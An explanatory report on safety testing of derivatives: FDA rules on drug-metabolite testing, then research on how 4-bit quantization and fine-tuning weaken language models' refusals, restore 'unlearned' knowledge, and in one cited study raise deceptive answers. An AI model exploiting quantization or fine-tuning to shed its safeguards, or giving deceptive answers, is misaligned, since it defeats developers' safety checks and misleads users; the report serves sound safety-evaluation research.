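For a drug that patients swallow, the company also has to check that the metabolite is stable in stomach acid. The body normally makes the metabolite after the drug has left the stomach, so an oral dose of the metabolite might break down before the animal absorbs it. Blood samples taken during the study show whether the animals had enough exposure.

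The company should finish these studies and send the reports to the FDA before it begins large-scale clinical trials, which are usually phase 3 trials, the last before approval. (Clinical trial phases are unrelated to the phases of metabolism.) People in the smaller, earlier trials may therefore take the drug before anyone has tested the metabolite separately.

In September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule to clarify that companies can use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before they try it in people. The decision tree for metabolites still depends on comparing people with animals.

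### Heart damage without a warning

In Case 3, the parent drug had no significant toxicity in any species. Nothing in the chemical structure of its metabolite, which the FDA calls M2 (unrelated to the M2 in Case 2), suggested that it would be more toxic than the parent or toxic in a different way.

M2 made up as much as 50 per cent of total exposure in people, compared with 15 per cent in dogs, 10 per cent in mice and only traces in rats. That difference alone meant the company had to test M2. In a short preliminary study, M2 damaged the hearts of all the dogs at every dose. Like M4, it was inactive at the drug's target receptor.

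M2 is the FDA's best argument for a rule based on exposure, because a company that tested only metabolites with a suspicious structure, or only metabolites of drugs that had already harmed animals, would have had no reason to test it.

However, the case does not establish that patients were in danger. Dogs that took the parent drug had some M2 in their blood and showed no significant toxicity. The heart damage may have appeared because the dogs in the second study had more M2, or because they received it directly. The FDA does not report how those dogs' exposure compared with patients', or whether anyone in a clinical trial had heart problems.

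The FDA's figures for Case 3 are also inconsistent. In 2008 the FDA gave the percentages as shares of the parent's exposure, but it now gives the same percentages as shares of the total. They can't be correct on both bases, because the total includes both the parent and the metabolite. A metabolite with half the parent's exposure, for example, makes up at most a third of the total. M2 exceeds the threshold either way, so the error does not affect the decision to test it.

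Regulators do not usually expect companies to repeat every type of study for a metabolite. For example, companies run separate animal studies of a parent drug's immediate effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system. The ICH regulators generally consider these studies unnecessary for metabolites, because doctors will already have checked for such effects in the first human trials. If the trials show an effect that the parent drug's animal studies did not predict, the company can consider testing the metabolite for it.

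### Exemptions

The guidance covers only small-molecule drugs, not biological products such as antibodies. Its largest exemption is for phase 2 metabolites, because most are inactive. This exemption excludes acyl glucuronides, which can rearrange into reactive forms. Most of the products that glutathione forms with reactive metabolites are also exempt.

Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi advise companies to justify exempting even a simple glucuronide or sulfate from testing if it occurs only in humans, reaches high levels or stays in the body for a long time. In one case, the FDA and a company examined a long-lived glucuronide because they could not tell whether it was reactive. The exemption concerns only the metabolite's own toxicity. The FDA covers drug interactions, such as the one between gemfibrozil and cerivastatin, in separate guidance.

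Highly reactive metabolites are usually not tested separately because they are too unstable to give to animals. Regulators assume that these metabolites contribute to whatever toxicity the parent drug causes in animal studies. This assumption holds for acetaminophen. Such compounds would rarely reach the 10 per cent threshold.

A metabolite that the body makes from another metabolite may also be exempt, even above 10 per cent. According to Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi, the exemption can apply if the animals were exposed to enough of the earlier metabolite and the body quickly removes the later one. The FDA's guidance does not specifically mention this exemption, and the agency considers it case by case.

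Prodrugs, which work mainly through a metabolite, can need more testing than the standard procedure recommends. Ordinary tests are enough if the test animals convert the prodrug much as people do. If the animals make too little of the active metabolite, the safety tests focus mainly on that metabolite, and the company has to follow the general timetable for testing a drug instead of the later one for metabolites.

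Advanced cancer is the clearest case in which regulators accept less testing because of the disease. The FDA's *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010), also an ICH guideline, states that human metabolites not covered by animal studies generally do not need a separate evaluation for these patients. The disease is often progressive and fatal, existing treatments have limited effect, and regulators want new drugs to reach patients sooner. Doses in cancer trials are also often close to those that cause harm, so patients and doctors already accept considerable risk. The guideline does not cover drugs to prevent cancer. For patients who are likely to survive a long time, whether more studies are needed depends on the existing data and the kind of toxicity the drug has caused.

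The FDA allows more limited reductions in testing for other grave diseases, such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), stroke and HIV. It may accept fewer or different metabolite studies if the drug is a major advance or if no approved treatment works. A company has to discuss these changes with FDA reviewers.

The FDA's guidance, last updated on March 5, 2020, is advice, and a company may use another approach if it satisfies the relevant laws and regulations. But the FDA also decides whether the drug can go on sale, so a company takes a risk if it doesn't settle whether a metabolite needs its own tests. Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi describe a drug whose developer identified a major, very long-lived human metabolite only late in development. Animals made the metabolite too, but the company had not characterized it well enough to compare exposures or assess its long-term safety in time. The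 FDA wanted more work in both people and animals, which delayed the drug's approval.

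## The dispute over the ten per cent threshold and what the rule has found

The FDA's decision tree for metabolites starts with a percentage. Dennis Smith and Scott Obach, two specialists in drug metabolism, have argued since the mid-2000s that companies should look at the amount instead.

### Amounts and percentages

If patients take 1 gram a day of one drug and 1 milligram a day of another, and their bodies turn a tenth of each dose into a metabolite, they make 100 milligrams of the first metabolite and 0.1 milligrams of the second. A percentage rule treats the two alike, despite the thousandfold difference. To examine the 1-gram drug as closely as the 1-milligram drug, a company would have to identify metabolites that make up only 0.01 per cent of the dose. The FDA applies its 10 per cent threshold to exposure in the blood, not to the dose, but the same problem arises because a tenth of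 a high concentration can be more than the whole of a low one.

Smith and Obach (2009), in *Metabolites in Safety Testing (MIST)*, recommend that companies consider the absolute exposure to a metabolite along with how it might cause harm, whether it circulates in the blood or only leaves in urine and feces, and how long the exposure lasts.

The amount matters most for reactive metabolites, because a cell has a limited supply of glutathione to neutralize them. NAPQI, a reactive metabolite of paracetamol, accounts for about 8 per cent of a dose, so it would count as minor under a 10 per cent rule. More than 80 per cent of drugs withdrawn because of idiosyncratic reactions had daily doses above 200 milligrams, though that figure would be more informative if compared with the doses of drugs that stayed on the market.

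An amount-based scheme needs more than one cut-off. One proposal is to identify every metabolite excreted at about 10 milligrams a day or more, which is 10 per cent of a 100-milligram dose but only 1 per cent of a 1-gram dose. For metabolites in the blood that differ a lot from the parent, the proposed cut-off is 1 micromolar. Most drugs act on their targets at lower concentrations, but above 1 micromolar even a compound that binds weakly could start to affect unintended receptors. Metabolites that closely resemble the parent would get attention if they might contribute more than a quarter of the parent's activity.

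The rule uses percentages partly because of how laboratories trace a drug through the body. Radiation limits cap the radioactivity in a volunteer's dose, whatever the amount of drug, so a 1-gram dose and a 1-milligram dose might each carry 100 microcuries. The detector counts radioactivity, so a metabolite that accounts for a tenth of either dose gives the same signal. Standard detectors measure a 10 per cent share reliably and a 5 per cent share adequately, but perform poorly below that. Ten per cent is therefore a convenient level to measure, but this is no reason to think that metabolites become dangerous there.

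The measurements behind the percentage are also rougher than a fixed threshold suggests, because whether a metabolite measures 9 or 11 per cent can depend on a study of about six healthy men. Ramamoorthy, Bende and colleagues (2022), in *Human radiolabeled mass balance studies supporting the FDA approval of new drugs*, examined 104 of these tracing studies for drugs that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018. The typical study had six participants, 86 per cent of the studies admitted only men, and 97 per cent used a single dose.

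A compound's share of the drug-related material in the blood can also mislead. When the body converts an amine drug into an acid, the acid tends to stay in the blood, attached to the protein albumin, while the amine moves into the tissues. The acid then looks like the major compound even if the organs contain mostly the amine. Measuring absolute concentrations in the blood would not solve this.

The percentage only determines which metabolites a company must examine further, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. To check coverage, the company compares absolute exposure in animals and people. Smith and Obach point out that animals often have more of a metabolite than people do, as in the FDA's Case 1.

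### The case for a fixed share

A fixed share is easy to apply because a company can calculate it from a single human study, without first working out how a metabolite might cause harm or how strongly it binds to a long list of receptors. The FDA chose ten per cent because it is consistent with other guidance.

Regulators can also depart from the ten per cent threshold. The international guideline makes an exception for doses below 10 milligrams a day, which covers the 1-milligram drug in the example above. It does not lower the percentage for high doses, so the 1-gram drug remains a problem, though reviewers can still ask about minor metabolites case by case. Coppola, Andersson and Cole (2019), in *The Importance of the Human Mass Balance Study in Regulatory Submissions*, write that European regulators generally want no further search for metabolites in the blood when the parent drug accounts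 for more than 90 per cent of the radioactivity there, but may make an exception if the molecule contains a worrying chemical group.

The FDA showed similar flexibility over vabicaserin, an experimental schizophrenia drug, when the agency's threshold was still 10 per cent of the parent drug's level. One metabolite, a glucuronide, reached up to 29 times the parent's concentration in human blood. At that ratio, a compound with only about 0.3 per cent of the glucuronide's concentration would have crossed the threshold, and the company would have had to make and measure several obscure metabolites. It proposed setting the threshold at 10 per cent of the glucuronide's level instead, and the FDA reviewers agreed.

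Low-dose drugs are another reason not to rely on amounts alone. In the tracing study of ozanimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, volunteers took 1 milligram. Ozanimod itself made up 6.7 per cent of the radioactivity exposure in their blood, and two metabolites together made up half. BioPharma Dive reported emails in which the developer, Celgene, attributed about 90 per cent of the drug's clinical activity and safety profile to one of the two, CC112273.

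In February 2018, Celgene announced that the FDA had refused to review its application for ozanimod because the sections on animal studies and clinical pharmacology were insufficient (Celgene, 2018). Ramamoorthy and colleagues, of the FDA, attribute the refusal to inadequate study of a major active metabolite, CC112273. The agency approved ozanimod in 2020, after Celgene had supplied the missing data. A cut-off in milligrams would have missed CC112273, but a scheme based also on a metabolite's activity, such as Smith and Obach's, would probably have caught it.

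### A fourfold difference in liver cells

European pesticide regulators have the same problem but no human trials to draw on. EU law requires pesticide makers to compare metabolism in human and animal liver material, and to explain or test any metabolite that appears only in the human samples. Hernandez‐Jerez, Adriaanse and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific Opinion of the Scientific Panel on Plant Protection Products*, set out how a panel of the European Food Safety Authority would do this. They call a metabolite disproportionate if it is more than four times as abundant in human liver cells as in the animals' cells at any sampling time.

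The number four comes from the way regulators set safe limits for pesticides, normally by dividing a dose that did not harm animals by 100. Within that 100, a factor of 4 allows for differences between species in how the body absorbs, converts and removes a chemical. If people make more than four times as much of a metabolite as the animals do, the difference exceeds the allowance. The panel's threshold therefore has a basis in toxicology that the FDA's 10 per cent lacks, although regulators use the factor of 4 by default instead of measuring the difference for the pesticide in question.

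The laboratory tests three concentrations at three time points, with three repeats of each, or 27 samples per species. If the animals made some of a disproportionate metabolite in their toxicity studies, the panel prefers to increase the safety factor instead of ordering another animal test. An additional factor of 2, for example, would raise the divisor from 100 to 200 and halve the permitted exposure. A drug company has less freedom to lower exposure, since patients need a dose high enough to treat the disease. When a metabolite needs a separate assessment, the panel would turn to computer predictions and cell tests before animal tests.

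A fourfold limit is not necessarily more lenient than the FDA's usual twofold limit, because the two apply to different measurements. The FDA compares blood levels at the doses that animals and patients receive, so a high animal dose can compensate for liver cells that make the metabolite slowly.

Liver experiments can also miss a metabolite. M27, a metabolite of the leukemia drug venetoclax, made up 12 per cent of drug-related material in human blood, but researchers did not detect it when they mixed venetoclax with enzyme-containing fragments of human liver cells. The European panel recommends whole cells, partly because they represent human metabolism better. M27 forms slowly and in two steps, but takes more than twice as long as venetoclax to leave the blood.

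R483, the diabetes drug candidate in the FDA's Case 2, shows a different limitation, which is that liver cells in a dish are a poor guide to how quickly a species removes a metabolite. The metabolite M4 was the main one in human blood but not in monkey blood. Yet M4 in excreta accounted for 12.1 per cent of the dose in people, 17.6 per cent in monkeys and 5.4 per cent in rats. Monkeys evidently made plenty of M4, so the difference in blood levels probably came from how quickly each species removed it.

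### How often companies test a metabolite directly

In *A decade of drug metabolite safety testing*, Luffer-Atlas and Atrakchi call direct testing uncommon, but their only figure, from the FDA committee, is at most one cancer study a year. They do not count the shorter toxicity studies or the genetic tests, which are probably more common because companies run them first.

The blood pressure drug azilsartan medoxomil went through the whole sequence. Its metabolite M-II damaged chromosomes but did not cause cancer in rodents. M-II made up 31.2 per cent of the drug-related radioactivity in human blood, three times the threshold. In people, exposure to M-II was about 55 per cent of exposure to azilsartan, the active compound, while in rats and dogs it was about 2 per cent. A rat would therefore have needed more than 25 times a patient's exposure to azilsartan to match the patient's exposure to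 M-II.

Besides the genetic tests and cancer studies, the company gave M-II itself to rats and dogs for 13 weeks and studied its effects on reproduction and development. The chromosome damage appeared in hamster cells without added liver enzymes. The mouse cancer study could be much shorter than the rat study because the mice were genetically modified to develop tumors sooner.

Without the metabolite rule, perhaps nobody would have tested M-II on hamster cells, so a critic could blame the rule for both the alarm and the years spent dispelling it. But the company could not have known beforehand that the alarm was unfounded. M4, the metabolite of R483, also tested positive for genetic damage, and no result from its cancer study seems to be public.

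Company scientists have described several other cases in print:

| Drug | Metabolite | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| R483 (diabetes) | M4, about 70% of drug-related material in human blood | Tested M4 in rats and began a cancer study after positive genetic tests |
| GDC-0276 (pain) | M12, over 50%; rats and dogs had less than 0.1% of human exposure | Tested M12 in rats; relied on rabbits, which make it, for the embryo-fetal study |
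| Vabicaserin (schizophrenia) | A glucuronide, up to 29 times the parent | Used mice instead of rats for long-term studies because mice make more of it |
| Venetoclax (leukemia) | M27, 12% | Ran no animal tests of M27 before the first approval, because the patients had advanced cancer |
| Ribociclib (breast cancer) | M13, which the company expected to exceed the threshold | Showed that male rats had at least twice the human exposure |

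The scientists chose these cases to illustrate methods, so the table doesn't show how common each outcome is. It does show several ways to avoid a separate test. For example, dogs had 0.9 times the human exposure to another GDC-0276 metabolite, M13 (unrelated to ribociclib's M13). When the company cut the planned human dose to a third, the ratio rose to 2.6, which made a borderline case clear without a new animal study.

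Regulators' reviews suggest that they fault companies more often for not knowing what is in patients' blood than for leaving a known metabolite untested. Coppola and colleagues found that 10 of 472 applications to European regulators between 2013 and 2017, or about 2 per cent, drew a major objection over how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolizes or excretes the drug. A company normally has to resolve such an objection before it can sell the drug.

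They also identified applications from about a decade that had raised major or minor questions about metabolites in blood. Five had no human tracing study, and eight others had one that did not characterize the metabolites well enough. For enclomifene, which the regulators refused to approve, the parent drug and the known metabolites together accounted for only about 3 per cent of total drug exposure. By contrast, Coppola and colleagues name just one drug, lesinurad, for which the regulators wanted more evidence about a metabolite already known to be disproportionate.

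According to Ramamoorthy and colleagues, the FDA turned down the first application for deutetrabenazine partly because the company's studies had not identified all the major metabolites. The company reanalyzed stored samples from its tracing study, and the second application succeeded. Ramamoorthy and colleagues surveyed 154 new drugs and found that 101 had a tracing study. For the rest, the companies usually gave good reasons for omitting one, such as the drug being a natural hormone or leaving the body unchanged. But the survey covers only approved drugs, and it does not count how many metabolites went on to direct testing.

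### What a low yield means

The best-supported finding is that animals given the parent drug usually have enough of its major metabolites too. Few metabolites therefore need separate animal studies, and the rule's main burden is probably the work of identifying and measuring them, plus the occasional delay. It is much harder to establish whether the rule makes patients safer.

In *A MIST conception*, Luffer-Atlas, Obach and Smith conclude that the process frequently leads to unnecessary assessment of stable metabolites. They describe two marketed drugs for which the additional animal studies did not appear to provide useful information about human safety, but two cases are weak support for such a broad claim. Luffer-Atlas and Obach also work for Eli Lilly and Pfizer, which have to pay for studies like these, though their jobs give them direct experience of what the studies find.

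A run of negative results would not prove the tests useless either. At one a year, the FDA's committee would have reviewed about ten cancer studies of human metabolites in the first decade of the rule. Even if one in four such metabolites caused cancer in rodents, all ten studies would be negative about 6 per cent of the time. The number of cancer studies may also fall for unrelated reasons, because companies can now sometimes use existing evidence to argue that a two-year rat study is unnecessary. *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence* recommends that these arguments also cover major human metabolites.

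A more favorable reading is that the rule filters well, sending only the few doubtful metabolites on to direct tests. Confirming this would require showing that the metabolites it exempted were harmless. In 2018, scientists from several drug companies reviewed the rule's first ten years and found it difficult to name a circulating metabolite directly linked to a safety problem. That is reassuring about stable metabolites, although researchers can rarely prove that a metabolite caused a particular harm. It is less reassuring about reactive metabolites, which seldom stay in the blood long enough for the rule to apply.

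The rule may also have changed which drugs companies develop. Most large companies began screening early candidates for reactive metabolites at about the time the FDA issued its 2008 guidance. They also started to look for human metabolites earlier, which gives them time to choose test animals that make the same ones, as the vabicaserin team did. Both practices would make direct tests rarer and harmful results less likely. The 2008 guidance may have encouraged these practices, but better instruments and the earlier drug failures could have led to them anyway. The European and American surveys can't be used to separate these causes, because they cover only drugs that reached an application, not those that companies abandoned early.

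## Quantized models

Quantization aims to keep a model's behavior the same, so the original's safety test results seem more likely to hold for quantized copies than for other derivatives. These results mostly hold for 8-bit copies. But as Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, and the evidence on those is mixed. Some refuse harmful requests much less often than the original, some refuse more often, and many hardly change.

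### Rounding five parameters

In the simplest kind of quantization, the levels are evenly spaced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the distance between them as

Δ = M / 2^(N − 1)

where M is the largest absolute value in a block of parameters and N is the number of bits. A parameter w then becomes Δ · round(w / Δ).

Suppose a block contains five parameters, and the largest in absolute value is −0.80. At 4 bits, the levels are 0.80 / 8 = 0.10 apart. At 8 bits, they are 0.80 / 128 = 0.00625 apart.

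| Original | 4-bit value | Error | 8-bit value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.33125 | +0.00125 |
| −0.12 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.11875 | +0.00125 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | +0.03 | 0.06875 | −0.00125 |
| 0.46 | 0.50 | +0.04 | 0.4625 | +0.0025 |

Some rounding errors are positive and others are negative, so many of them cancel when the model combines thousands of parameters at each step. As a result, a 4-bit copy can be nearly as capable as the original.

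Rounding to 4 bits removes most small changes to a model's parameters and enlarges a few. Suppose training the model to drop one behavior moved the second parameter from 0.33 to 0.31. At 4 bits both values round to 0.30, so the copy loses the change. At 8 bits the copy keeps it, because 0.33 rounds to 0.33125 and 0.31 rounds to 0.3125. A parameter that moves from 0.36 to 0.34 crosses the boundary between two 4-bit levels, so its 4-bit value drops from 0.40 to 0.30, which is five times the original change.

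### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget things such as private information or copyrighted text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the forgetting survives quantization. They applied six forgetting methods to models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the models. Four of the methods also train the model to keep its other knowledge. At full precision, models trained with those four retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83 per cent after quantization to 4 bits.

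The table shows the results of one of the four methods on the novels. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| The same model after training to forget them | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
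| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

At full precision, the model made to forget the novels did no better than one that had never trained on them, so it would have passed a test, but its 4-bit copy could reproduce much of the text. Like the heart damage in the FDA's Case 3, the problem showed up only when researchers tested the derivative itself.

Zhang and colleagues say that about 89 per cent of the original knowledge returned in this result. That figure matches a comparison with the 4-bit copy of the original model (75.6 out of 85.3). Compared with the full-precision original, it would be 76 per cent. The 83 per cent average also seems to use a 4-bit baseline, so it probably overstates how much of the full-precision model's knowledge came back, but the recovery is large either way.

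The cause is probably the same as in the five-parameter example. Forgetting methods change the parameters very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Their peak learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is typically 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the training of Llama 3 8B. Most of the changes are too small to survive rounding to 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ are more elaborate 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding, but the forgotten news articles returned with them too. One forgetting method kept the material out of the 4-bit copy, but only because it had also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

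Zhang and colleagues propose SURE, a remedy that makes larger changes but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With SURE, the 4-bit score in the example fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on related material the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Combined with a different forgetting method, SURE cut the full-precision score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. The results also depend heavily on the settings.

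The experiment used news and novels, not weapons research, so it doesn't show directly that dangerous knowledge would return in the same way. But the explanation doesn't depend on the subject. Quantization restored nothing to the model trained without the novels (last row of the table), which suggests that leaving hazardous material out of the training data carries less risk of quantization restoring it than trying to remove it afterwards.

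### Why average accuracy can stay the same

Companies usually defend a compressed model by showing that its average accuracy has hardly changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined how much that average can hide, using published question-by-question results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a test. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong was typically about five times the change in average accuracy. In 145 pairings, the compressed model's average accuracy exactly matched the original's, but in 128 of those it got different questions right.

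Singh's most extreme example compares two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 math problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1 per cent of the answers were right only in one copy and 8.5 per cent only in the other.

Switched answers may not matter much if they are spread evenly over a math test, but they matter more if they are concentrated in one behavior, and refusal is an obvious candidate. Kaya cites earlier work showing that refusal depends largely on the first few words of a reply and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. If quantization changes those first words, it can therefore change the rest of the reply.

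The ordinary kind of quantization, post-training quantization (PTQ), rounds the numbers in a finished model. Quantization software tries to keep the model's numerical outputs close to the original's, and isn't usually designed to preserve safety behavior. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that matching outputs doesn't show when safety behavior is lost, and proposes adding that behavior to the objective.

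### What happens to refusals

In one of the broader audits, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized versions of four models on four safety benchmarks, including a new set of 1,067 difficult questions. Four of their six methods round a finished model, while the other two train the model with the rounding in place so that it can adapt. Both approaches could weaken safety, and the versions that involved training tended to be less safe. No method was best in every case. At 4 bits, for example, QUIK worked well for Llama 3.1 8B but badly for Mistral 7B, for which AWQ worked best. At 2 bits, Llama's scores on a multiple-choice safety test fell significantly, while Mistral's fell only mildly.

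On the same multiple-choice test, the 4-bit models did better on average than the originals. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because the test also failed to distinguish the normal Llama model from a version whose refusals someone had deliberately removed.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It flags copies whose refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while the quality of their ordinary answers improved or fell by no more than 2 points. A company that checked quality first might well have approved these copies. The formats whose names begin with Q are for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and the digit gives the approximate number of bits.

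| Format | Copies tested | Copies flagged | Largest change in refusals, by an AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Kadadekar flagged copies by a separate count of refusals, so one Q3_K_S copy was flagged even though the AI judge's largest change was only 8.2 points. By that count, the flagged AWQ and GPTQ copies lost between 12 and 68 points. The two largest losses were both in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the study. A second AI judge relabeled 11,470 answers and did not clear any of the flagged copies.

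The finding about quality is less certain than the one about refusals. Quality scores for the two worst copies rose by more than 8 points, which is odd for a one-billion-parameter model after quantization. The score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so it may be a poor measure of quality. If so, the copies are no safer, but a better quality test might have caught some of them.

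Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They collected about 322,000 responses from nine models at full precision, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy gave in to harmful prompts no more often than the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safeguards and whose failure rate rose from 18.5 to 36 per cent. Prasad and Pal consider temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, riskier than quantization. At high temperatures, vulnerable models refused much less consistently, even where their average failure rate changed little.

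Quantization can change behaviors other than refusal. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization significantly raised the rate of deceptive answers and the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, while its instruction-following scores stayed high. The three behaviors deteriorated independently.

Companies that host models also compress the key-value cache, which holds the model's working memory of a conversation. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals, although its ability to predict text worsened by only about 3 per cent. Even a standard 8-bit cache format changed many of Qwen-2.5-7B's decisions about whether to refuse. Cache compression does not change the parameters, so a customer could use the exact model the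 developer tested and still get different refusals.

### Why the studies disagree

The AWQ results for Llama 3.2 3B are hard to reconcile. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's copy fell 22.7 points, but Kaya found no significant change. They used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Kaya's experiments suggest that the copies could also differ.

Kaya quantized three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and tested them in two ways. In one test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. An AI judge found harmful content in 24.2 per cent of the continuations from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 18 per cent for the original. Kaya also read a sample and estimated the increase at 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). In the other test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise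 harmful requests to get around refusals. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45 per cent of them at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more innocent requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

To test whether any disturbance of that size would affect these models in the same way, Kaya made other altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Some had the same rounding errors shuffled among neighboring parameters, and some had random noise of equal size instead. On average, these copies behaved much like the originals. Kaya also reversed the sign of every rounding error, so that a parameter that had gone up by 0.03 went down by 0.03. The changes in behavior also reversed direction, though neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. Doubling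 the errors made the original changes in behavior larger, and halving the errors made those changes smaller.

The effect therefore seems to come from a copy's particular pattern of rounding errors, which can differ between two 4-bit copies of the same model. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama 3.2 3B, and Q4_K_M changed neither model. The largest change Kadadekar found with Q4_K_M was also small, so it looks like the most dependable 4-bit format in these studies. However, Kaya tried it on only two models, and one of six Q4_K_M copies still failed Kadadekar's full set of safety checks.

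Quantization's effect on general ability is more predictable. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* used more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints to derive formulas that predict how much quantization degrades a model, given its size, the amount of training data and the number of bits. Larger models and models with less training degrade less. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* found that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to make their largest errors on the same passages of web text, with an average correlation of 0.82 between methods.

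Nobody has a comparable formula for refusals. Neither the number of bits nor the loss in the model's ability to predict text predicted Kaya's results. With half-size rounding errors, Llama 3.2 3B predicted text almost as well as before, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. Larger size may help here too, since *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. But the large drops in refusal come from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether the biggest open-weight models have the same problem.

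### Developers' tests of their own compressed models

A developer that releases a compressed version of its own model is better able to test it than a volunteer is, because the developer already has the original's test results and the equipment to repeat the tests. There is little public evidence that developers do so, and most of it concerns accuracy.

Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. They came from research papers on quantization methods, official model cards for quantized models and software vendors' documentation. None came with a threshold, set in advance, for how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with the individual answers behind the claim. Five had too little information for Singh to assess the numbers. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and a sample of 16 can't represent the whole industry. The audit didn't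 look at refusals, so a developer in the sample may have run safety tests on its compressed model. But if official claims about accuracy are this hard to check, a user has little reason to read them as evidence about safety. Kadadekar describes the usual practice as testing quality first and safety later, if at all.

### What a re-test would cost

Singh also calculates how many questions a developer needs to show that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. If the two models give different results on a share p of the questions, and the developer wants to show that their averages differ by less than a margin m, the number is

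n = p · (2.487 / m)²

With the constant 2.487, the risk of wrongly declaring two models equivalent is 5 per cent, and the developer has an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if there is truly no difference. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, 14 per cent of results typically change. At that rate, showing equivalence to within 2 points takes 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to 8,656.

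The same formula gives rough sample sizes for testing refusals. In Kaya's test with prewritten openings, quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits changed the result for 18 per cent of the prompts. At that rate, a developer would need about 450 prompts to rule out a change of 5 percentage points or more, and about 2,800 to rule out a change of 2 points. Both numbers are manageable for a small model. Xu and colleagues estimate that their complete audit of a compressed cache takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor. The audit also recovers much of the lost refusal behavior.

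Judging the answers can take more effort than generating them. Kaya read 800 replies and found that the AI judge agreed with the human labels on only 78 to 90 per cent of them, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge missed many replies in which the model had begun to comply. These estimates also cover only refusals. Repeating an expert evaluation of biological or hacking knowledge would presumably cost far more. Rounding also seems less likely to add such knowledge than to restore what a developer had tried to remove.

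A developer whose 4-bit copy fails the test can try another format, release an 8-bit copy instead, or repair the safeguards. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a patch for models that are already quantized. *Q-realign* (2026) builds the repair into quantization itself, and restored the safeguards of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The repaired copy has a new pattern of rounding errors, so it needs its own test.

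## Fine-tuned models

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary work rarely mean to change how it responds to a request for help with fraud. Yet in most of the experiments described below, training on harmless data made models comply with more harmful requests. Some fine-tuned models were as safe as the original or safer, and nobody can yet tell reliably in advance which ones will be. (People can also strip out safeguards on purpose, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous a derivative could become.)

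### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the answers in the training data more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as finding the change Δθ that minimizes

−Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original parameters, p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the training answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. A firm's 5,000 questions about tax law include no requests for help with a bomb, so the sum gets no worse if the model stops refusing such requests. Training can therefore move the parameters that refusals depend on, and nothing in the new data holds them in place.

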